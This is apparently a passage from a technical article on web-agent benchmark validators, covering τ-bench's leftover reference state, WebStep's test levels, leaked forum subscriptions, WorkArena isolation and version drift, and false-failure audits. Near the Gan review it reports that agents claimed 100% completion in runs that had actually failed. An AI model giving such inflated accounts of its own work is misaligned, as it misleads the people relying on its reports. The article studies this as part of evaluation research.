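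Chen made 21 variants of the seven defects and tried them on the shop, the airline and a small artificial domain. Of the 63 combinations, 57 behaved measurably differently from the correct validator, and the checks detected 54 of those. They missed the same variant in all three domains, a validator that hides its own crashes. INV-4 tests what happens after a crash, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure when the crash was hidden. The checks raised no alarms on the correct validator. Because Chen wrote all the defects, 54 out of 57 does not estimate the share of unknown defects the checks would find.

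#### A reference solution left in the database

The audit also found that τ-bench's validator never restored the agent's database after executing the reference solution. Its verdict was still correct because it had recorded the agent's end state before the reset. τ-bench's own software uses that verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the fault does not affect its scores.

Chen's evaluation software, however, scored each run a second time after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution's changes, so the second scoring compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check. Chen attributes the wrong scores to both the unsafe side effect in τ-bench and the second scoring in the evaluation software.

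The faulty scores covered 4,320 runs from four agents on 30 shop tasks with various simulated customers. Chen could not repeat the runs exactly, so he replayed their recorded function calls on a clean database and scored the results. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, with 1,244 runs changing from pass to fail and none changing the other way.

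The replay appears to be accurate. All 33,402 recorded responses from the functions matched the originals character for character. The 137 runs that had ended at the step limit without going through the faulty code also kept their original verdicts.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
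| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

The original gap of 0.3 points between the top two agents was too small to show which was better. After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6 points). The new top two are again too close to rank.

If the corrected verdicts are right, the original scoring passed 83% of all incorrect runs. The share ranged from 70% for Qwen3.8-Flash to 94% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and this difference allowed the ranking to change.

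A browser validator could cause similar trouble if it opened another page in the agent's tab to read a value. The first verdict might be correct, but a second call would start from the wrong page. BrowserGym can call the validator after every action, so the page change could also disrupt the rest of the agent's run.

Chen recommends that developers of evaluation software run two tests automatically whenever they change the code. Neither test needs a language model or a person. The first scores a finished run twice and checks that the verdicts match. The second checks that the agent's end state is still there after the session.

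Chen also tried and failed to apply the checks to a second, independently built benchmark. That benchmark creates the reference solution's end state only inside its own run loop, so outside software could not reconstruct that state to test whether a correct run passes. This test is easier in BrowserGym, because a builder can call `setup()`, `cheat()` and `validate()` separately.

### Four levels of validation in WebStep

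Websites written by the benchmark's builder need testing too. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, which has 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites. Each site runs on a formal model that defines its possible states and what every action does to them. The pages only display the model's current state. An agent clicks and types in the browser, while the model records meaningful steps such as opening a message or placing an order.

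Chung and colleagues validated each site at four levels:

1. Unit tests check the model without a browser. They confirm that valid sequences of actions work, invalid actions fail, searches and filters return the right items, and each page reveals only the information it should.
2. Interaction tests operate the page through Playwright with raw mouse and keyboard input. They check that nothing covers the controls and that each click has the intended effect on the model.
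3. A browser replays every task's oracle from start to finish. Each action has to change the state, the whole sequence has to run without error, and the end state has to pass the validator.
4. People inspect early agent runs for errors in the validator, ambiguous data, and differences between the validator and the task's specification.

The levels catch different faults. A "Buy" button hidden behind a banner would pass the unit tests, because the model can place the order, but fail the interaction tests. A task that asks for the cheapest bag when two bags tie for the lowest price could pass the first three levels, but someone reading an agent's run would be more likely to notice that the agent chose the other bag for a good reason.

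WebStep reduces that risk by generating exactly one item that meets all the requirements. In many tasks it also adds similar items that differ only in a detail visible on their own pages, such as the seller. These would make good near misses, because the builder could have the oracle buy one and confirm that the validator returns 0. The four levels, as Chung and colleagues describe them, do not include wrong solutions of this kind.

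The published scores also depend on a rule outside the validator. Some agents found the right item but consistently failed to take the last action, such as placing the order. Chung and colleagues count such a run as a success if the agent had reached the right item and gathered enough information to act. An oracle with its last action removed would therefore get 0 from the validator but could still count as a success in the published results. Control runs should be scored the same way as the agents' runs, including any rules that the evaluation software applies after the validator runs.

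## Isolating runs and keeping tasks working over time

A validator that is correct on every control run can still misjudge a real run, because its check depends on the run starting from a particular state. It compares the end state with the task but usually can't determine which run produced that state.

Suppose the task is to create a user account for Maria Lopez, and the cleanup after an earlier run failed. Her account still exists, so a validator that searches for it by name will pass an agent that does nothing. Saved display settings can have the same effect. If the last agent sorted the incident list by priority and the platform saved that setting, the list may open in the order the next agent has to produce. The validator can also leave data behind, as τ-bench's did when it never removed the reference solution.

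State left over from earlier runs also causes false failures. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in VisualWebArena, a relative of WebArena whose tasks involve images. The task's validator checks only that three forums are absent from the user's subscriptions. If an earlier agent had subscribed to one of them, a later run would score 0 even if it did the task correctly.

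Two agents working in the same instance at the same time can interfere with each other. The expense validator sketched earlier requires all unrelated expense lines to stay the same. If a second agent adds a line in the meantime, the first agent fails even if it made no mistakes. Isolation therefore matters most when a validator checks strictly for unwanted changes.

### Six successes from old forum subscriptions

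Wei and colleagues found leftover state in their own results. They were comparing formats for showing a page to an agent, and some of their tasks asked the agent to subscribe to a forum on a Reddit-like site. With an invented forum called "books", the error works like this:

1. The first agent opens "books" and clicks "Subscribe". The site adds "books" to the list of subscriptions in the sidebar, and the validator reads the list and correctly returns 1.
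2. The evaluation software should now restore the site, but the setting for this, `require_reset`, does nothing on the forum site. The subscription remains.
3. A later agent, using the same account, gets a task that requires a subscription to "books". It never opens the forum.
4. The validator reads the sidebar, finds "books", and returns 1.

The validator's reading of the sidebar is accurate both times. The second verdict is wrong because the first agent did the work.

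Nine VisualWebArena tasks had validators that read this list. Agents passed these tasks 37 times, and in six of those runs the agent had never visited the required forum. Those six runs were less than 1% of the study's 645 VisualWebArena successes, but three of them came from one small model, Gemma-3-4B, when it received pages as text only.

Changing the leaked successes to failures altered the conclusion of only one of the six comparisons that Wei and colleagues rechecked. Gemma had passed 8 of 203 forum-site tasks with text alone and 2 with text plus an annotated screenshot, a lead of 2.96 percentage points for text (95% interval 0.49 to 5.91). After the correction, the lead was 1.48 points (−0.49 to 3.45), so the data no longer showed that text was better.

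The audit probably missed some leaked successes. It found none among 37 in WebArena, but it tested only whether the agent had reached the forum. An agent can open a forum that an earlier agent subscribed to, see an "Unsubscribe" button, and stop without doing anything. Wei and colleagues confirmed one such run by hand, but they still count it as earned in their figures. The two benchmarks also share one forum container and one account, so a subscription made in one could affect the other unless someone restores the container in between.

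A simple precaution is to call the validator before the agent's first action in every scored run. If it already returns 1, the run should not start. This is the do-nothing control from the previous section, applied to the actual starting state instead of a clean one. The builder should also test the reset by making a visible change, resetting the site, and checking that the change is gone.

### A new account for every task

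WorkArena++ runs on ServiceNow instances that the company hosts remotely, so it cannot simply restore a saved copy of its environment. Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge that these instances are hard to standardise without access to the proprietary code. An installer gives every instance the same system settings, visual themes, knowledge bases, and layouts for lists and forms. Each task then runs in a new user account, which WorkArena++ creates at the start and deletes at the end.

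The new account isolates personal settings well. If an agent hides a column in the incident list, the change disappears with the account, and the next agent sees the standard columns.

It isolates shared data less well, because all accounts on an instance use the same tables of incidents, laptops and expenses. WorkArena++ reduces the overlap by tagging a task's records. An agent that follows its instructions will leave records with other tags alone, but one that deletes the wrong records could spoil another agent's task. A chart that counts every incident on the instance could also change while an agent is reading it.

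The validator could separate the agents' work by counting only changes made by the new account under test. This is easy for records that store the name of whoever last edited them. Deletions are harder to attribute because the record that would have stored the name is gone.

Deleting an account also doesn't delete the records created for the task. A user called xhluca reported in WorkArena's issue tracker, under the title *Workarena L2 fails with*, that a run had crashed after about 19 seconds because the software that prepares pages for the agent failed to parse one. The run's log, from July 2025, shows that WorkArena still looked up problem records after the crash and deleted them with individual requests. If the connection had dropped halfway through, some of the records would have stayed on the server.

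The crash also had nothing to do with the agent's ability, so a reward of 0 would be misleading. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes a separate "error" status for faults in the evaluation system. A WorkArena builder could give crashed runs the same status and repeat them on a clean instance.

Some changes may remain after the account is gone. In a September 2025 copy of WorkArena's setup guide, Drouin and colleagues still warn users to undo any changes they make while exploring as the administrator, such as altered list views or pinned menus, because these persist and affect the benchmark.

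### Containers, hosted instances and live sites

A container packages an application with its data, so the builder can discard a used copy and start a fresh one from the same image. WebArena's sites run this way.

| | Resettable container | Hosted instance | Live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Restored from an image | Cleaned up record by record | Outside the builder's control |
| Parallel runs | One copy per agent | Separate accounts, or several instances | Shared with the public |
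| Software version | Fixed by the builder | Limited to what the vendor offers | Changes without notice |
| Validator's access | Database, files and pages | Whatever the vendor's interfaces expose | Mostly pages and recorded traffic |
| Repeating an old run | Possible if someone kept the image | Possible while the old release is available | Often impossible |

Containers are the best choice for isolation, but restoring one takes time and disk space. According to ServiceNow, WebArena's full GitLab installation is over 100 GB, and even a small demonstration version takes two to three minutes to start. A three-minute restart before each of WebArena's 812 tasks would add about 41 hours to a sequential evaluation. Builders therefore have a strong incentive to restart less often, which is safe only if the tasks run between restarts don't change anything that a later task depends on.

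A site hosted in a container can also link to the public internet. Wei and colleagues found that agents followed such links from the forum site in 2.9% to 6.4% of runs. If no task needs outside connections, blocking them prevents this.

A hosted instance is the only realistic option for many commercial products, and it gives the agent the real software. But the vendor decides which versions stay available. ServiceNow first told WorkArena users to request an instance of its Vancouver release. By September 2025 the guide specified the Washington release, and Drouin and colleagues warned that the coming Zurich release would make Washington instances harder to get. In the guide for version 0.5.3 of the package, ServiceNow instead provides instances through a restricted repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to users who apply for access. This probably makes it easier to keep users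 on the same set-up, but outside researchers now depend on ServiceNow's approval.

Live sites are best for testing how an agent handles the current web, but they are the worst choice when scores must be reproducible. For example, BrowserGym's Eiffel Tower tutorial uses live sites, and its oracle would stop working if Google renamed its search button.

### Rerunning the oracles after an update

ServiceNow changes often. *Australia Patch 3* (2026) came out on 16 June and *Australia Patch 4m* (2026) on 23 July, 37 days later. If an agent's score falls after a patch, the agent may have become worse, or the patch may have broken some tasks.

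Rerunning the oracles helps to distinguish broken tasks from changes in the agent. If two of WorkArena's 33 templates stopped working, they would account for 20 of the usual 330 runs and could lower a score by up to 6.1 percentage points without any change in the agent.

ServiceNow's demonstration scripts already contain most of such a rerun. As ServiceNow publishes it, however, the WorkArena++ script lists the evaluation seeds but never passes them to the environment, so it doesn't necessarily test the instances behind the published scores. For the original WorkArena tasks, a maintenance version could look like this, where `save` is the builder's own function:

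```python
for task, seed in scored_tasks:
    env = BrowserEnv(task_entrypoint=task)
    try:
        env.reset(seed=seed)
        chat = []
        idle, *_ = env.task.validate(env.page, chat)
        env.task.cheat(env.page, chat)
        solved, *_ = env.task.validate(env.page, chat)
        save(task, seed, build_tag, idle, solved)
    except Exception as error:
        save(task, seed, build_tag, error=error)
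    finally:
        env.close()
```

The correct results are 0 for `idle` and 1 for `solved`. The `finally` line closes the environment even after a crash, so a broken task is less likely to leave records behind for the next one.

If an oracle that worked before the update now fails, trying the task by hand can help show what broke. If the person can't finish it either, the task is broken. ServiceNow's *Xanadu security and notable fixes* includes such a fault, in which sort options vanished from a search results page after an upgrade. If the person finishes and gets a reward of 1, only the oracle's script needs repair, but if the reward is 0, the validator is probably at fault. According to ServiceNow's *All other Xanadu fixes*, work notes appeared with extra line breaks after the Washington upgrade, which could cause a validator that compares displayed text exactly to reject correct work.

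Rerunning the oracle can miss an update that makes the validator too lenient. ServiceNow's *Washington DC Patch 5* describes a fault in which, under certain settings, an invalid database query returned every row of a table instead of none. With this fault, if an update renamed a field that a validator searches by, the validator's query would become invalid and return every row. If the validator passes a run whenever the query returns a record, the oracle would still score 1, but so would an agent that does nothing. The `idle` check in the code above would catch this.

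The rerun also misses changes that affect only the agent. A longer page, for instance, could push a button out of the agent's truncated input without affecting the oracle. To detect this, the builder can run the same agent before and after the update, but small differences may be due to chance. When Wei and colleagues repeated runs with the same model and settings on 224 tasks, 12% to 14% of the outcomes changed. They estimate that two success rates have to differ by about four percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

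### What the release notes record

Safety CLI's *Browsergym* reproduces the public release notes for BrowserGym versions 0.10.0 to 0.11.2. The entries include repairs to benchmark software, but none mentions a task that a ServiceNow update broke. Several concern isolation. Version 0.10.2 added a function that prepares a benchmark's back end, and version 0.11.0 fixed it. Version 0.11.1 added tools for dependency graphs, which record which tasks have to wait for others. Exceeds AI's automatic summary of code changes also describes a more reliable full reset for WebArena, with status checks and a wait for the reset to finish.

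Other changes affected what the benchmarks measured. BrowserGym 0.11.1 limited WebArena and VisualWebArena tasks to 30 steps. An earlier BrowserGym release adopted a new version of WebArena that mostly corrected typos in the task instructions, according to the same notes copied by Safety CLI. For WebArena 0.2.0, Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of webarena* lists corrections to the evaluation data for tasks 301 and 302. An agent could therefore get different scores under the same benchmark name, even if neither the agent nor the websites had changed.

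### Version numbers and checksums

A published score should identify the task, the validator and the environment that produced it. WebArena-Verified identifies the first two. Each result includes the task's revision number, the benchmark's version, and the checksums of validator code and task data mentioned earlier. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it.

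Version numbers and checksums complement each other. A version number can point readers to notes that explain a change, but it doesn't reveal an edit to a validator if someone forgets to increase it. A checksum changes whenever the validator is edited, but it doesn't show whether the edit fixed a typo or reversed a verdict. Revision numbers for individual tasks are especially useful because they let readers compare scores from two releases on only the unchanged tasks.

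Neither checksum covers the website. To identify it, the builder can record the image identifier for a container or the build tag for ServiceNow, such as `glide-australia-02-11-2026__patch3-05-25-2026` for Patch 3. The build tag identifies the software but not the data or settings on a particular instance, so the builder should also record the installer's version. The record should include the step limit and the versions of BrowserGym, Playwright and the browser too.

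The list of scored tasks also needs a version. Wei and colleagues excluded two of their 205 forum-site tasks, which changed the denominator of every success rate on that site. Each of their result files records which task list it used, and an analysis that relies on the old list fails a check, so the two lists aren't mixed unnoticed.

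## When correct work is marked as failed

Even with a clean starting state and fixed versions, a validator may reject a correct run because the agent's answer has an unexpected form, the agent reached a valid outcome the builder did not foresee, or the stored reference answer is wrong. Broken tasks also lower scores, but they are a separate fault because nobody could have completed them.

### Answers in an unexpected form

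WebArena's original validators checked many answers by comparing text. ServiceNow gives "Quest Lumaflex™ Band" as a sample answer. An agent that replied "Quest Lumaflex Band" would have found the right product, but a literal comparison would reject it over the missing trademark sign. A validator that required an exact match would also reject a full sentence containing the correct name.

The wording of the instruction is often part of the cause. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark modelled on WebArena, reports that WebArena's vague instructions often caused reasonable answers to be marked as failures, and that vague output format requirements made some verdicts unreliable. If the instruction doesn't specify a format, the agent can't know which one the validator accepts.

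It can be unclear whether a run with a badly formed answer should count as correct. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. The agent found a time of about 3 hours 24 minutes and reported full progress by its fourth step, but it issued its final actions in an invalid format, and the run ended in an execution error. The agent did the research, but a user whose software could not read the final command would have received no answer. Whether this is a false failure depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test command format.

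### Valid outcomes the builder did not foresee

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a listing for a Google Pixel phone on a classifieds site and make an offer in a comment. If two listings are suitable but the validator checks for a comment on only one of them, an agent that comments on the other gets 0.

Validators also fail correct work outside the browser. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports eight runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in which the agent found a valid solution that the validator did not accept. These validators check the state of the machine instead of comparing text, but better evidence doesn't prevent the error if the condition for a pass is too narrow.

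### Wrong and outdated reference answers

A reference answer can be wrong from the start. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, corrects the answer to WebArena's task 50 from 24 orders to 21. Under the original check, an agent that counted correctly would fail. WebArena's shop runs on a fixed copy of its data, so the original count was presumably wrong rather than outdated.

On live websites, a correct reference answer can become outdated. *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on WebWalkerQA, whose questions require navigation through public websites. The evaluation excluded questions whose reference pages were inaccessible or no longer supported the stored answer, leaving 420. If the excluded questions had been kept, an agent that read the current page accurately could have been marked wrong because the stored answer came from an older version. Dating each reference answer makes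 these cases easier to find.

### Broken tasks

The same evaluation left out 23 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified because the copy of Wikipedia they need could not be downloaded. Counting them as failures would have capped every agent's score at 97.2%.

Other broken tasks depend on the machine or on outside services. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage on a virtual machine whose power information folder was empty. In AssistantBench, agents answer questions using the live web. One agent looking for a restaurant got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo, and then Google showed it a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors.

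If a fraction $b$ of the tasks is broken, an agent that completes a fraction $s$ of the others scores $(1-b)s$, assuming the validator makes no errors. When the same tasks are broken for every agent, this lowers all scores by the same proportion and doesn't change the ranking. On live sites, however, a CAPTCHA may stop one agent but not another, which can change the ranking.

A deliberately impossible task is not broken in this sense. For example, Zhou and colleagues included a request for the contact number of a shop that doesn't publish one, and the agent can pass by reporting that the number is unavailable.

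### Expert labels for 1,302 runs

AgentRewardBench measures most directly how often scripted checks reject correct work. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The runs cover 351 tasks from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agents' stated reasoning, and labelled each run as successful or not. They could also consult the website when the screenshots were not enough.

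Measured against these labels, the benchmarks' own validators had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, meaning that they passed little more than half of the runs the experts judged correct.

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of passes for each success the experts found. The last column shows this ratio per 100 successes.

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | Passes per 100 expert-judged successes |
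|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% | 68 |
| WorkArena | 100.0% | 91.9% | 92 |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 38.5% | 46 |

On ServiceNow's basic WorkArena tasks, the validators passed only correct runs and rejected few correct ones. On WorkArena++, also from ServiceNow, they rejected more than 60% of the runs that the experts considered correct. The experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 18.4% of the WorkArena++ tasks, but its official score was 8.1%. These percentages are consistent with 16 and 7 successes in 87 runs.

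The WorkArena++ sample is small. The agents rarely succeeded, so the 83.3% precision could come from as few as 10 correct passes out of 12. The recall estimate is based on a few dozen correct runs at most and could change noticeably with another sample.

The experts could also be wrong. A second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs. On ServiceNow, a database check can detect details that are easy to miss in screenshots, such as a ticket that the agent closed on the form but never saved. Some of the apparent false failures on WorkArena++ may therefore be the experts' mistakes. I would be surprised if such mistakes explained most of a gap this large, but the overall figures can't rule it out.

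Volunteers in the human trial of WorkArena++ could see the validator's verdict and try again, so their high success rate is consistent with the low recall.

### How the scripts reversed two agents

False failures can also change which agent appears better. On WebArena, the experts and the scripts ranked two agents in opposite orders:

| Agent | Success rate by experts | Success rate by scripts |
|---|---|---|
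| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |

The percentages are consistent with 78 runs per agent. For GPT-4o, the experts counted 33 successes and the scripts counted 20, a net difference of 13. For Qwen2.5-VL, the experts counted 26 and the scripts counted 23, a net difference of 3.

The earlier formula for the measured success rate, $\text{score} = r s + f(1 - s)$, helps explain the reversal. The scripts pass correct runs far more often than incorrect ones, so if their recall $r$ and false-pass rate $f$ had been the same for both agents, their errors would not have changed the agents' order. If the experts' labels are correct, at least one of these rates must therefore have differed between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL.

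Lù and colleagues do not report recall for each agent, so the formula leaves several explanations open. One is that the scripts recognised Qwen2.5-VL's correct work more often. If WebArena's overall precision of 79.0% applied to these two agents together, about 9 of their 43 passes would be false, or roughly 9% of their 97 incorrect runs. With $f = 0.09$ for both agents, the formula gives

$$r_{\text{GPT-4o}} = \frac{0.256 - 0.09 \times 0.577}{0.423} \approx 0.48$$

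and the same calculation for Qwen2.5-VL gives about 0.70.

At the other extreme, the scripts may have recognised both agents' correct work equally well but passed more of Qwen2.5-VL's incorrect runs. If recall was 53.8% for both, the false-pass rate would have to be 5% for GPT-4o and 17% for Qwen2.5-VL. A mixture of the two explanations is also possible. In all these cases, correcting both scores by the same amount would not restore the experts' ranking.

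Neither ranking is well established. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, the 9-point gap in the experts' judgments has a standard error of about 8 points. The gap in the scripts' results is smaller and runs in the other direction. In this example, the evidence that GPT-4o was the better agent is weaker than the evidence that the validators treated the two agents differently.

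### An audit of 150 failed runs

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026) examined 150 public runs that had been scored as failures to find out why each had failed. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld and 93 from AgentRewardBench's collection, so the audit is not independent of the study above.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled every run separately. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they had agreed. The final labels for the other 46 runs come from the two models alone.

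| Benchmark | Failed runs | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The "wrong verdicts" column combines false failures and broken tasks. Overall, 15.3% of the failures should not have counted against the agent (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). WebArena and AssistantBench have the same rate of wrong verdicts, but for different reasons. All five on WebArena came from string matching. In one, an agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts of a books forum but scored 0. The five on AssistantBench were all broken tasks, so a better way of comparing answers would not have changed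 any of them.

The rates for individual benchmarks are imprecise. With 5 wrong verdicts out of 23, the 95% interval for WebArena runs from about 10% to 42%. The labels are also uncertain because reviewers disagreed. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% by Claude Sonnet to 20.2% by one of the human groups. This set deliberately included the difficult cases, so disagreement on a random sample would probably be lower.

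Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet identified 6 instead of 10. A benchmark's mistakes are therefore harder to find when it publishes only its agents' actions and final answers.

### Is WorkArena free of false failures?

The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed WorkArena runs. That does not show that the rate is zero. The 95% upper limit $p$ satisfies

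$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.025$$

which gives $p \approx 14\%$. If about one WorkArena failure in seven were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain none 2.5% of the time. One of the 24 runs was also unclear, so the evidence is slightly weaker than the zero suggests.

The audit's result may apply only to WorkArena's basic tasks, where AgentRewardBench also found few false failures. The audit took its runs from AgentRewardBench, which used 18 basic WorkArena tasks, out of the benchmark's 33 templates, and 100 WorkArena++ tasks. The WorkArena++ tasks were all at level L2, because Lù and colleagues considered L3 too hard for the agents of the time. The audit labels its runs only as "WorkArena" and does not specify whether any came from WorkArena++.

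Even if some of the runs did come from WorkArena++, the studies would not necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Recall is calculated over all correct runs, whereas the audit's rate is calculated over all runs marked as failed. On WorkArena++, for example, the validators missed at least 9 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 16 successes, or 56%. They failed 80 of its 87 runs, so 9 false failures make up only 11% of the failures, which is below the audit's upper limit of 14%.

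In general, the share of failures that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-r)s}{1-\text{score}}$$

If agents truly succeed on 10% of WorkArena++ tasks and the validators have the 38.5% recall and 83.3% precision that AgentRewardBench reports, only about 6% of the runs marked as failed actually succeeded. A random sample of 24 runs marked as failed would include no successful ones about one time in five, even though the validators reject most correct work.

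The same validators would understate a better agent's score by much more. If an agent truly succeeded on 60% of the tasks, and the validators' recall and false-pass rate stayed the same, nearly half of its recorded failures would actually be successes. An audit of weak agents' failures can make a validator look much more reliable than it will be with strong agents. All four agents in AgentRewardBench are now old, so neither study can show how often WorkArena's validators reject correct work by current models.

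I think the evidence supports reasonable confidence in WorkArena scores on the basic tasks, and much less in scores on WorkArena++. The most useful next step would be for people to review a strong agent's failed L2 and L3 runs, including the final database records.

### A human review of WebArena-Lite

In October 2026, Gan and colleagues published a review of this kind for WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They ran GPT-5.5 in four set-ups and reviewed every run that the original validator had failed. All four set-ups used MASM, a component that analyses the effect of each action and updates a written memory. Two also gave the agent Guide Text, which describes useful steps without giving the answer. The agents were limited to either 15 or 25 steps.

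| Set-up | Steps | Original successes | Corrected successes | Recovered | Failures reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASM | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 | 7.8% |
| MASM and Guide Text | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 | 10.3% |
| MASM | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 | 11.5% |
| MASM and Guide Text | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 | 10.5% |

The review recovered 47 successes in total and raised each score by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. About 10% of the original failure verdicts were wrong. This is less than the 21.7% that the July audit found on WebArena, but close to the bottom of that estimate's interval. The agents and tasks also differ, so the two results are compatible.

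The corrections change comparisons as well as scores. With MASM alone, the original validator recorded six fewer successes at 25 steps than at 15, which would suggest that a longer limit made the agent worse. After correction, the difference is one task. At 15 steps, Guide Text appeared to have no effect on the total, but the corrected scores show a gain of three tasks. That gain and the corrected gain of six at 25 steps could both easily be chance (*p* = 0.55 and 0.39, respectively, in Gan and colleagues' paired tests).

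The reviewers reversed a failure when the agent gave an equivalent answer in another format, added harmless extra text, used a different order where the task did not specify one, or completed a change that the final check had missed. They did not accept unfinished forms or an agent's own claim of success. In one run, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report. The reviewers upheld the failure, even though the agent's memory recorded substantial progress.

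Agents' claims of success would have been a poor guide, since in the best set-up the agent reported 100% completion in 7 of the 102 runs that still counted as failures. The reviewers also checked whether the correct state lasted until the end and whether the agent gave the required response, to separate false failures from runs in which the agent reached the right state and then spoiled it.

The review reversed failures but left passes alone, so a corrected score could only stay the same or rise, and any false passes remain in it. The true success rates may be lower than the corrected ones, particularly since WebArena's loose text matching can pass wrong answers. Reviewers could also see the original verdict, which might have influenced their judgments. Each set-up ran only once per task, and at least one task showed signs of state left over from an earlier run.

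A builder who repeats this exercise should therefore review a sample of passes with the same care. Either way, it is worth publishing both scores, as Gan and colleagues did, so that readers can see how much depends on the reviewers' corrections.

### The repair in WebArena Verified

ServiceNow's researchers tried to remove these errors at their source with WebArena Verified, which they presented at a workshop in December 2025. They audited all 812 WebArena tasks, corrected reference answers and validators, and clarified ambiguous instructions. WebArena Verified also uses recorded network traffic for scoring, as described earlier, but the changes that matter most for false failures are to the wording of the task, the form of the answer and the rules for comparing it.

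#### Stating the answer's form

The instruction now states the form of the answer. In an example from ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the agent must count successful orders for each month from May to December 2022. The instruction specifies a list whose entries each have "month" and "count" fields. An agent no longer has to guess whether the validator requires a sentence, a table or a list of numbers.

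Some questions were too open-ended for this to be enough. One originally asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences. Two careful readers could choose different sentences, so checking against any fixed reference would reject some good answers. ServiceNow changed the instruction to "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product."

The new version has one checkable answer, but it is also a different task. The agent no longer has to decide what counts as a criticism, and critical three-star reviews no longer matter. The change is sensible for a benchmark that needs exact scoring, though a higher score on the repaired task may reflect an easier question as well as a fairer validator.

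#### Structured answers and status codes

Because the structured answer keeps the retrieved data in its own field, a polite introduction or an explanation can't interfere with the comparison.

The status field replaces the catch-all "N/A" that WebArena expected for impossible tasks. ServiceNow provides codes for situations such as nonexistent data, actions the site does not allow and lack of permission. For the shop with no contact number, the natural code is `NOT_FOUND_ERROR`.

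More specific codes make it easier for an agent to identify an obstacle correctly but report a code the check doesn't accept. If a site has no button for a requested action, one agent might report that the action isn't allowed and another that the button wasn't found. Both have recognised the obstacle. Unless the benchmark's builder defines the codes clearly in the instructions or accepts more than one of them, the more specific codes would create a new kind of false failure.

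#### Comparing values by type

The validator converts both the answer and the reference to a standard form before it compares them. In ServiceNow's example, the agent returns order counts for "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The steps are:

1. The validator reads the first field of each entry as a month and the second as a number.
2. It converts "Jan" to "january", "Feb" to "february" and 12 to 12.0, and treats the other entries in the same way.
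3. It compares the converted list with the expected one and requires an exact match.

The mixed month names no longer matter, but a count of 11 instead of 12 still fails. Similar rules cover dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates. The result file stores the agent's answer before and after conversion, which helps a reviewer tell whether an error came from the agent or the conversion.

Type-aware comparison only handles differences that the builder has anticipated. It can't correct a wrong reference answer or accept a second valid listing on a classifieds site. Somebody has to review the task itself to find those problems, so the manual audit of all 812 tasks was as important as the new comparison code.

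#### How much it helped

ServiceNow reports that the new version reduced false failures by about 11% on one baseline agent. If this is a relative reduction, most of the problem remains. In AgentRewardBench, WebArena's validator wrongly failed 46 of every 100 correct runs. An 11% relative reduction would lower that to about 41, and a reduction of 11 percentage points would lower it to 35. These figures are illustrative, since the baseline agent may have started from a different rate. A comparison with expert labels on several strong agents would be much more informative.

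#### Two versions of the hard subset

WebArena Verified Hard is a smaller set of difficult tasks from WebArena Verified. It contains 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in ServiceNow's later release, so two scores reported under this name may come from different task lists.

ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* explains how the researchers chose the 258 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from eight agents' runs, then took up to three tasks from each category, or two from categories that were easy for most agents. They excluded tasks that use only the map site because of contamination problems, and kept all 48 multi-site tasks.

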